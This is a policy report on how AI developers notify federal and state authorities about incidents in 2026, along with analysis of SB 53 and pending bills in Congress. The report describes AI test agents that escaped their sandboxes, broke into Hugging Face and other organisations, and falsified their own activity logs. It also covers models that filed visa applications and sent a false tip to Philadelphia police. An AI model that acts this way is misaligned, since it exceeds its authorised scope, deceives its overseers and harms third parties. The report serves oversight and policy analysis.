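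Ferguson's position creates a similar difficulty, because he helps lead the task force and also heads the FTC's investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over agents that escaped from testing. Stan reported in early October that formal demands for information were weeks away. The FTC can demand company documents anyway, but a developer's voluntary report of another escape to the task force could show the FTC's lawyers what to ask for. A written promise that the FTC would not use these reports as evidence would reduce the risk, as a similar promise to pilots does in aviation.

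The White House's informal demand took days to set up, whereas CISA has spent more than four years on its rule under CIRCIA. It can also cover kinds of incident that legislators did not foresee when they wrote the state laws, and companies cannot avoid it by finding a gap in a definition. These advantages depend on officials using their discretion consistently. A company on good terms with the administration might get only a phone call after a late report, while one in a dispute with it might lose the right to serve foreign customers. A future president could also drop the arrangement without asking Congress.

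More conventionally, the Pentagon could ask AI developers to accept contract terms for reporting control incidents and stolen weights, modelled on its existing clause for cyber incidents. These terms would create an enforceable duty without a new statute, and both sides would agree in advance on the deadline and the definition of an incident. They would bind only companies that wanted the Pentagon's business.

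### CISA and the states

CISA is not among the task force's leaders. The day after Trump announced the group, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) described the agency as "nowhere to be seen" in the project. The omission is odd because the task force's assignment includes coordinating with critical infrastructure operators, one of CISA's main jobs.

The Director of National Intelligence is the only task force leader who heads one of the agencies that lead the federal response to cyberattacks under the 2016 directive. A report to the task force about stolen weights would therefore reach someone well placed to ask whether a foreign government was responsible. But the task force would have to pass the report to other agencies to get the victim technical help or open a criminal investigation.

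CISA could still receive such reports in other ways. It is one of the three agencies behind the October guidance, so a developer can notify it directly. CIRCIA's forwarding duty, once in effect, should also require the Pentagon to pass cyber incident reports to CISA, although the task force could argue that it is not an agency. The duty will not apply to control incidents that involve no threat to a computer system, such as an unauthorised payment.

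State offices have no formal place in any of these arrangements. According to Stan, the task force is to deal with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, critical infrastructure providers and AI companies, a list that leaves out state governments. The three agencies in the guidance are all federal, and no public account of Michael's system mentions sending reports to Cal OES or DFS.

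A White House demand cannot override a state law, so a developer that told the task force about a critical safety incident would still have to file with the state offices. If lives were in immediate danger, telling only the task force would probably not satisfy the states' 24-hour rules either, because the task force is neither a law enforcement nor a public safety agency.

The states could connect to the federal channel in two ways. An official at Cal OES or DFS could use the guidance as a short list of recipients for forwarding reports, which the state statutes do not provide. The state offices could also use their power to accept equivalent federal standards in place of their own. They would find it hard to approve guidance that lets each developer score its own incidents. A published system from Michael, with a fixed deadline and a clear definition, would have a better chance. They could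 not sensibly approve a system that the White House kept as secret as the June framework, because they could not compare its standards with their own.

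## How have developers told federal authorities about state-backed misuse?

Hackers and propagandists working for foreign governments use American AI models through ordinary accounts, so the company that runs a model may notice a campaign before its victims or the FBI do. No general federal law requires the company to tell anyone. Anthropic says it has alerted government authorities to several campaigns. Both Anthropic and OpenAI describe selected cases in public threat reports, but neither names an agency it told in the cases below.

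### The Chinese espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Anthropic's Claude model against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded.

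Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign. During that time it closed accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and "coordinated with authorities" as it gathered intelligence. It does not say when in those ten days it first contacted the authorities. Some of them may have been foreign, since some of the targets were.

The public learned of the campaign on 13 November, about two months after Anthropic detected it. No law governed this timing. SB 53 had not yet taken effect, and the campaign would almost certainly have fallen below its threshold because nobody has reported deaths or a billion-dollar loss.

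On 26 November, within two weeks of publication, three Republican chairmen cited Anthropic's findings when they invited Anthropic, Google and Quantum Xchange to testify at a hearing (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony*, 2025). In its letter to Anthropic, the committee wrote that the company had "reportedly" coordinated with authorities (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025). Although the committee oversees CISA, it relied on published accounts for this point.

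On 2 December, eleven weeks after Anthropic detected the campaign, Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025) wrote to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. They asked when Anthropic had notified his office or an agency that office coordinates with, which agencies were helping the company and the victims, and whether the hackers had targeted federal agencies or contractors. They requested answers by 9 January 2026, but no reply appears to be public.

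Logan Graham, an Anthropic research leader, testified at a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing on 17 December. In the committee's transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Representative Shri Thanedar urged a ten-year extension of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, arguing that its protections encourage companies to share what they know about threats.

### Later cases from Anthropic and OpenAI

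Anthropic's next major account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic published it on 10 September, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic does not say when it detected most of the cases, so the public may have waited anywhere from ten days to nine months to learn of each one.

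One case involved a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a hacking group associated with Russian foreign intelligence. The operators targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, as well as people connected to US foreign policy. Anthropic describes no specific notification in this case, saying only that it shared intelligence from all its cyber cases with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". Microsoft had published a report on part of the same activity in July, two months before Anthropic's account.

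Anthropic says a user linked to Iran compiled public information, including a list of American personnel, to recommend targets among US naval forces. Anthropic closed the account and shared intelligence with "government authorities". It gives no dates, though the United States fought a war with Iran in 2026 and a delay of even a few days could have mattered to the Navy.

The third case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's safeguards blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military research institute was to carry out the proposed research, which would have made a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Such work can help scientists develop vaccines, and Anthropic does not claim that the researchers intended harm. The company shared its findings with government authorities and with other AI companies whose models the researchers could access.

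For other cases, Anthropic reports little beyond closing accounts. A Chinese state security bureau used Claude to collect details of overseas protests, including the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Anthropic's account of that case does not mention telling the Canadian police. A Chinese military researcher built software for suppressing air defences and set its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic lists account bans and improved safeguards in response, but no specific notice to a government. It may have given one, since the report says elsewhere, in general terms, that the company shares information "as appropriate".

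OpenAI has publicly disclosed even less about notifying federal authorities. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably operating from China, that the company closed. One spread complaints that data centres were raising Americans' electricity bills, and the other attacked US tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI found that neither attracted much of an audience. It published its findings to help industry, governments and the public recognise similar campaigns, but the report does not mention any private notice to an agency.

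| Case | Detected | Who was told | What was shared | Made public | Official response on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage (Anthropic) | Mid-September 2025 | "Authorities", victims, industry partners | Intelligence gathered over ten days | 13 November 2025 | House hearing and senators' letter |
| Russian espionage (Anthropic) | No date given | "Authorities" and industry partners, "where appropriate" | Unspecified intelligence | 10 September 2026 | None found |
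| Iran-linked targeting of US naval forces (Anthropic) | No date given | "Government authorities" | Unspecified threat intelligence | 10 September 2026 | None found |
| Virus research at a military institute (Anthropic) | May 2026 | "Government authorities" and other AI companies | Investigation findings | 10 September 2026 | None found |
| Chinese influence campaigns (OpenAI) | No date given | No agency recorded | The public report | June 2026 | None found |

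### Why companies report without a duty

A company can close an account, but it can do little else to the person behind it. In the virus research case, the operator of the platform that gave researchers access to Claude returned within days under new identities. Anthropic also closed the accounts of a group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons, but the group had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude. The FBI can obtain warrants, and intelligence agencies can follow a group across many companies' systems. A developer that wants to stop a group, rather than just move it to a competitor, therefore has a practical reason to contact these agencies.

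Many of these cases also involve crimes against others. When state-backed hackers break into a manufacturer, the developer has evidence that investigators need, and it is usually better off offering that evidence than waiting for a subpoena. Large technology companies have dealt with the FBI and intelligence agencies over foreign hackers for years, so their security staff often know whom to call.

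Developers also share information with one another. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* quotes OpenAI's first disclosure of this kind, in which the company credited information sharing with Microsoft for helping it disrupt five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia.

Anthropic has had another reason to notify federal authorities since the June 2026 export controls, because the Commerce Department might reimpose them if the company broke its promise to report significant misuse. Its notices since then have been voluntary only in that no statute requires them.

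Developers' reputations are also at stake in these disclosures. Anthropic says it has "a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse". WDBO, a Florida radio station, noted that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public that autumn and had published its report two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over safety concerns. OpenAI also had an interest in exposing the two campaigns it reported. One opposed the data centres it depends on, and OpenAI connected the other to accounts falsely claiming that ChatGPT users' data had leaked.

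These interests affect which cases reach the public, though they do not make the findings false. A company looks vigilant when it catches a foreign spy, but it has much less to gain from announcing that its own model broke into someone's network. A company that reliably reports espionage may therefore not report incidents caused by its own models as reliably.

### What the company decides

Without a rule, the developer chooses which cases to report. Anthropic describes its published cases as the "most notable and novel" rather than typical. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, an analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, discusses Anthropic's data on 832 accounts, about two-thirds of which had used AI to write malicious software. Outsiders cannot tell how many of these accounts Anthropic reported to an agency. In a separate check of 30 days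 of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It used its own criteria to decide which of the rest were worrying.

The developer also chooses which authorities to tell. An FBI agent, an NSA analyst and a foreign police force would each count as "authorities", but they would use the same report differently. The Navy would need to know about the Iranian case quickly, whereas the report on virus research would be more useful to the health and intelligence agencies. If Anthropic told only one agency, the others depended on that agency to pass the information on. The public record does not show whether it did.

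Developers also choose what their reports contain. Anthropic's public reports often include technical traces that other companies can use to find the same attackers, which is more than SB 53 would require. But in the biological cases, the company did not name the countries, the institutions or some of the pathogens, to protect the scientists involved. It may have given officials the full details, but they could not have required it to do so without a subpoena.

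A company that reports everything it sees can still miss much of a campaign. Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic can monitor only its own models for misuse, and capable attackers may use other providers or open-source models to avoid detection. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that the company increasingly encountered groups that seemed to use several models. In the virus research case, the platform sent requests to a competitor's model after Claude refused them. Companies do share warnings, and a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a political influence operation in Kenya. But a company that receives no tip may regard the activity it sees as too minor to report.

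### Does voluntary notification already work?

Opponents of a reporting duty could cite these cases as evidence that state-backed misuse does not require one, and the 2025 espionage case partly supports that argument. Anthropic contacted authorities within about ten days of detecting the campaign, sooner than the 15 days that SB 53 allows for the narrower class of events it covers. Anthropic also warned victims directly, which SB 53 does not require. It is unclear whether Anthropic would have met New York's 72-hour deadline.

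It is harder to show that the government used the information. No federal advisory or prosecution appears to credit any of the notices in the table. This is weak evidence that the government didn't use them, because agencies often conceal their sources and state-backed hackers usually live beyond the reach of American courts. Cairncross could have settled the question for the 2025 case by answering the senators' questions publicly.

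Company disclosures and federal action have matched most closely on distillation, the copying of one model's abilities into another. Anthropic publicly accused Chinese AI companies of this in February 2026 and made further accusations in its September report. CyberScoop reported that US security agencies made a similar accusation that same week. The timing suggests that officials and developers were working from some of the same information, though no published evidence shows that a company's notice prompted the agencies to act. The American developers were also the victims, which gave them a strong reason to complain.

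Federal warnings about AI-assisted attacks are weaker evidence that developers report misuse to the authorities. In 2026, the NSA, CISA, the FBI and other agencies issued a joint advisory about attackers using AI-written code to prepare attacks on industrial equipment. The passages quoted in PC Gamer's *'This is not a theoretical risk—it is an active threat'* do not credit any AI developer. Anthropic's Iranian user had also researched weaknesses in industrial control products, but that overlap does not show that the user was connected to the attackers in the advisory.

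On 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against government, law enforcement and other critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the bureau announced no arrests or charges and did not identify the attackers or the agencies they had targeted. Skinner does not credit any AI company with alerting the FBI. She writes that CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, which suggests that federal agencies learned of at least some of them from the victims.

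The warning is less likely to be linked to developers' reports because of the tool it concerns. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026), the tool is ARTEX, an open-source program for testing computer security that attackers began to abuse within weeks of its release in July. The FBI first issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November and dated the abuse to August or earlier. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the December warning listed 102 internet addresses for defenders to check.

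In September, two months before the FBI's first alert, Anthropic warned that freely available attack tools were spreading. But the warning was general and discussed other tools, so the FBI could not have learned from it where ARTEX was in use. ARTEX is open source, so people can download it without registering with an AI company. If attackers connected it to a commercial model, the model's developer might have seen part of the campaign, but if they ran it with a model on their own computers, no developer would have had anything to report.

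## Who was told when AI models acted outside their tests in 2026?

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that AI models under test had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic also disclosed that a model had filed visa applications with the State Department and that another had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. No law named a federal agency that these companies had to tell.

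The table gives the dates that companies, victims, officials and journalists have made public. "Unknown" means that no date appears to be public, so a company may still have notified someone privately.

| Event | Detection | Notice to the victim | Notice to a federal body | Notice to a state | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face: week of 13 July. OpenAI: 19 July, linked to the breach on 20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July. OpenAI told unnamed authorities, date unknown | Unknown | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
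| OpenAI agents break into an application run by a customer of Modal Labs, July | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 28 July, through the press |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website, May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September, through the press |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations, from April | 24 July | 27 July, for the two that Anthropic could reach | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
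| Fourth Anthropic breach, date unknown | Unknown | Date unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 9 September |
| Meta model breaches an outside company, date unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Early August |
| Google model breaches three companies, date unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Date unknown, before mid-October |
| Anthropic model files 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August | Late September | 8 October | 8 October (State Department, also the victim), 9 October (White House) | Unknown | 9 October |
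| Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police, 18 July | Late September | 7 October | 9 October (White House) | Unknown | 9 October |

In every case with known dates, the company took longer to notice what its model had done than to tell the victim. OpenAI raised its first alert eight days after the Hugging Face intrusion began and told Hugging Face the next day. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest breach by its models and three more days to contact the organisations affected. A deadline that starts at discovery, as California's does, would have shortened only the time between discovery and notification, which was the smaller part of the delay.

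### The Hugging Face breach

According to OpenAI, agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the attack itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack that an autonomous AI agent ran from start to finish. By then the company had reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible.

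CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, an article based on Reuters reporting, adds that the FBI had received an alert before OpenAI noticed anything. The bureau therefore had a complaint about an unknown attacker while OpenAI, which had the best evidence, was unaware that it did. Hugging Face hired outside forensic specialists and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events. Commercial AI models refused to help because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from a hacker, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own computers. Earlier notice from OpenAI could have spared it some of this work.

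Accounts differ on when OpenAI and Hugging Face first spoke. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates that contact to 16 July. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* cites four people who said the companies did not communicate until 20 July, which may not count OpenAI's earlier enquiry as a customer. All three accounts agree that the companies connected their investigations on 20 July, when OpenAI asked for help with stolen login details it had found and Hugging Face recognised them.

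OpenAI announced its role the next day. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, without giving dates or naming an agency. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, although its chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

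OpenAI could have told someone earlier. Its monitoring raised an alert on 27 June about the same kind of test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July its responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI told the supplier of the affected software about a security flaw on 6 July and resumed testing on 7 July. It now says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

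Software companies have long reported flaws to one another, which probably explains why the supplier heard within a day. They had no similar custom of telling the government when their agents misbehaved. Even without an outside victim, the 5 July discovery would almost certainly have counted as a control incident under the federal guidance that appeared in October. A company following that guidance would have notified federal agencies several days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The agencies might not have been able to prevent the attack, but they would have known whom to ask when Hugging Face reported an unidentified AI agent.

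No one independent of OpenAI has examined its decisions about whom to tell. The company commissioned METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, to study how its agents behaved. Fortune (2026) reports that their 91-page analysis covered 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local says it covered 26 June to 13 July. Both periods end a week before OpenAI notified Hugging Face. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well the company had investigated the incident or repaired the damage.

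The public learned of other victims in stages. On 28 July, Axios reported in *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) that Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, had confirmed that the agents also hacked one of its customers. The next day, Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's detailed account with OpenAI's short one. OpenAI's 37-page report, published on 26 August, describes how its agents used an account at another company, identified only as "Organization 1".

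According to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI in September to agents that had hijacked a German website in May. OpenAI had not previously disclosed that incident.

### Breaches that companies found by looking back

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. In the most serious case, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data.

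Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July and initially reached two of them. Neither had noticed the intrusion, so neither could have reported it to the FBI, and federal agencies depended on Anthropic to learn of these breaches. The company's account does not mention telling any agency.

Anthropic disclosed a fourth breach in September. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company said it had notified all affected parties, and that all four breaches happened in tests built by the same outside partner, the security firm Irregular.

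Much less is public about Meta and Google. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Meta's disclosure came within days of OpenAI's. Johnson links to news accounts of one outside company breached by a Meta model and three breached by Google's Gemini. The dates when Meta and Google detected the breaches and told the victims remain unknown.

In another case, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute revealed on 4 August that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test, according to a letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office. CNN (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it was working with the institute to gather more details, so the British government seems to have known more about the incident than the model's American developer did. It is unclear whether any US agency heard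 about it before the public did.

### The visa applications and the false police tip

The October cases involved no break-in. AP's *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and submitted a form suggesting it might have information about a killing.

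The police did not know about this until Anthropic told them on Wednesday 7 October. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never sent to an officer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the department criticised the 81-day delay. Anthropic does not appear to have explained why it did not tell the police as soon as it detected the tip.

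According to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), Anthropic told the State Department on Thursday 8 October that a model had submitted 19 visa applications in August and one in May through the department's public website. Hoefer says the model was supposed to complete a practice copy of the form. A State Department official said that staff had processed none of the applications and that the model had not compromised any of the department's systems.

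The two known victims heard before the White House did, because Anthropic did not contact the Super Intelligence Force until 9 October. That order makes sense when a victim needs to correct its records, but it left Anthropic to choose whom to warn first. If the applications had been part of a wider problem affecting several departments, each department would have learned only about its own case until Anthropic briefed the White House.

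Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published the same day, does not name the organisations involved. The company says it left out their names at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Some of the websites belonged to state and local governments, and Anthropic says it notified each agency. At least one state agency may therefore have received a notice as a victim, which differs from a report to Cal OES or another office that oversees developers.

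The public learned the names from other sources. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) carried the police department's account before Anthropic's report came out, and Curi and colleagues identified the State Department.

### Did the Hugging Face breach meet California's definition?

At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident require harm that did not occur:

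- **Access to model weights.** The breach injured nobody, and OpenAI has not reported that anyone outside the company obtained its weights.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The breach resembles one kind of conduct in this definition, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But nothing suggests that the damage approached $1 billion, or that the attack killed or seriously injured anyone.
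- **Loss of control.** OpenAI's agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack, and OpenAI did not notice for days. In ordinary language that is a loss of control, but nobody died or suffered an injury.

The fourth category, deception, does not require harm. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) checked the breach against that category's conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it.

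Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions from OpenAI. Later evidence suggests that they had. Mission Local reports that METR found agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, which looks very much like deceiving the developer monitoring them.

The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to produce it. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability, so deception of the company was a side effect. Arnold and Llerena also think the breach arguably meets this condition. KQED reads the exclusion too broadly when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

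The dispute is therefore about whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy, because the breach caused limited financial loss and no injuries, and was far from a disaster that kills dozens of people. They also point out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions.

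However, "demonstrates" could also cover an incident that reveals the risk is higher than people had thought. On that reading, there is a good case that this incident qualifies, because about 700 agents joined an attack on a real company without instructions and some falsified records, according to Mission Local. The state's view is stronger if the incident itself must have brought a catastrophe closer. SB 53 does not settle which reading is correct, and no court appears to have ruled on the question.

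Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI published its full report and METR and Redwood published theirs. Cal OES has shown no sign of changing its view in response to the reports. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair reason not to require reports of every stolen password at an AI company, but it does not address a breach in which the AI was the attacker.

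Arnold and Llerena object more generally that officials often need a detailed report to decide whether a model deceived its developer or revealed a new risk. Under SB 53, the developer must decide this itself before it has any duty to report. They would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or expose security failures. A company could send a short notice first and a full account after containing the problem.

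Even if the breach had qualified, SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to tell California any sooner. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 4 August, two weeks after the company's public announcement.

The false police tip falls outside the deception category because the model misled the police, and the definition covers only deception of the developer. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local he believes the Hugging Face breach would have fallen under SB 1047, his earlier and stricter bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

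### How the news travelled

Victims and journalists often supplied the information that a reporting system would normally collect. Hugging Face alerted law enforcement and published the first account of its breach, and Reuters uncovered the German case. But victims can report only what they notice, and the two organisations Anthropic first reached in July would not have known they were affected if the company had not searched its own records.

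A lack of disclosure is also hard to interpret. In July, KQED observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed such failures, and warned that others might have had them too. Meta and Google later turned out to have had them. Judging the companies' safety by their disclosures in July would have penalised the two that had been more open.

Each company also chose its own federal contact. OpenAI spoke to authorities it has not identified, and three months later, in October, Anthropic contacted the White House and the affected agencies. Neither company's public account mentions CAISI, the federal body best equipped to reproduce a model's behaviour, though they might have contacted it privately under their testing agreements.

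No federal agency was responsible for comparing these accounts. Axios noted in September that Congress had not defined an AI incident or decided who should investigate one. Anthropic's review shows that comparison can uncover breaches, but it depended on both companies acting voluntarily. Anthropic began looking two days after OpenAI's announcement and found its own breaches within another day.

An agency that received confidential reports could have sent the same warning to every developer. It could also have asked whether other companies used tests built by Irregular, since all four of Anthropic's breaches came from Irregular's environments. But it could not have compared incidents that nobody had detected. Anthropic did not know about its April breach until July, so before then an agency would have had little to compare except OpenAI's early alerts.

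### How officials responded

House members introduced a "kill switch" bill two days after OpenAI's announcement, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Mission Local reports that lawmakers have also demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail".

Representative Greg Casar and colleagues wrote to Anthropic on 10 August. Among other questions, they asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual activity in the tests before 23 July, including unexpected network traffic. The answer would help establish when Anthropic could have known about the breaches, which matters for any rule whose deadline starts when a company has reason to suspect an incident. In a later letter, they complained that the company had not answered this question and asked who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. Casar's office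 published both letters.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta, who enforces SB 53, has announced an investigation of the Hugging Face breach. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the state Assembly's privacy committee, questioned whether any company was complying with the law.

Philadelphia officials met Anthropic representatives after learning of the false tip, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026). The police department told AP that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

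The strongest federal response was the Super Intelligence Force's disclosure demand of 9 October. The task force also told Anthropic to offer remediation services to the affected organisations and any Americans harmed. Curi and colleagues note that the task force's statement did not specify a penalty. It also did not name an agency for companies to contact.

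## What would the bills in Congress require?

Several bills in Congress would require developers to report AI incidents to the federal government, and most would send the reports to the Commerce Department. None had become law by early December 2026. Bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

Two House bills from the summer set out a reporting duty in detail. Three broader proposals followed in late November and December, with stronger powers over dangerous models.

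### Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). That was about two weeks before OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give the Commerce Secretary 180 days to decide which models and developers the bill covers. The Secretary would base that decision mainly on what models can do, whereas the state laws use computing power. A company that modified someone else's model heavily enough could also have to report.

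A covered developer would have seven days to report after it knew, or reasonably believed, that one of these things had happened:

- A model seemed to be trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get round safeguards, resist being shut down or gain access it should not have.
- Someone obtained model weights without permission or made a credible attempt to steal them, or a model appeared to be copying weights out of its test environment by itself.
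- A model showed abilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks on important systems, or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.
- A model showed, without prompting, that it could automate or greatly speed up AI research, and the developer believed this could have serious consequences for national security or public safety.
- One of these events was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk, and only luck or an outsider prevented it.

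The last item covers a narrow kind of near-miss. If a model gave a user accurate instructions for making a pathogen, and no harm resulted because the user was just curious, the developer would have to report it. If the developer's own filter had blocked the answer, the near-miss clause would not apply because the safeguard would have worked.

The items on dangerous abilities have no equivalent in the state definitions of a critical safety incident. They could require a report when testers discover such an ability, before anyone has misused it. The bill excludes misbehaviour in a test only if the test was designed to provoke it, the model was not in ordinary use and the behaviour did not suggest the model would act the same way outside the test.

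Developers would have to send further reports as they learned more, whereas such reports are optional in California and New York. Each report would cover the suspected attacker, the failed safeguard and the likely effect on national security, as far as the developer knew them.

The bill would protect companies that report incidents much more strongly than existing federal channels do. Reports would be exempt from FOIA and state records laws. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer in a civil or criminal case, and no government could use it to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action. If a developer reported that its agent had broken into a business, the FTC could not build a case on that report. The business could still sue using evidence from other sources, and agencies could use the report to contain the danger.

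The Commerce Secretary could share reports with law enforcement and intelligence agencies, including the FBI, but would not have to. The same protections would apply to the copies. Within 48 hours of receiving a report of an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, the Secretary would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs, including the Speaker of the House. The list does not include the chairs of the two homeland security committees, which oversee CISA.

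Commerce could inspect a developer's records, issue subpoenas and demand information missing from a report. It could fine a developer up to $2 million for a violation, and each further day would count as a separate violation. The bill gives Commerce no power to take a model offline.

The most likely objection is that Commerce would receive too many reports. Advanced models often try to get around restrictions during testing, and many new ones could help with cyberattacks, so a developer might have to file a report for nearly every model it trained. Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office replies that Commerce would write the thresholds with advice from developers and other experts, which it says would ensure that the framework "reflects technical realities and avoids unnecessary burden on industry". It also says that companies could file an early notice and complete it later.

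Another difficulty is that Congress could pass a reporting rule and then treat the larger question of AI safety as settled. Moran wants to keep the subjects apart because, according to a Reuters report relayed by PYMNTS, he believes a separate reporting bill would be more likely to win support from both parties.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Legislators circulate discussion drafts for comment before introducing a bill. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft also covered workforce training, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards.

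The draft gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department, the same period as California's SB 53. It also gave CAISI a statutory basis. *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists an authorisation of $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, ten times its 2026 allowance.

Most early criticism of the draft concerned its proposed three-year override of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that a House Democratic commission on AI also found the draft inadequate.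 Industry and labour groups opposed it as well, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

The sponsors argued that companies need a uniform national standard "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*.

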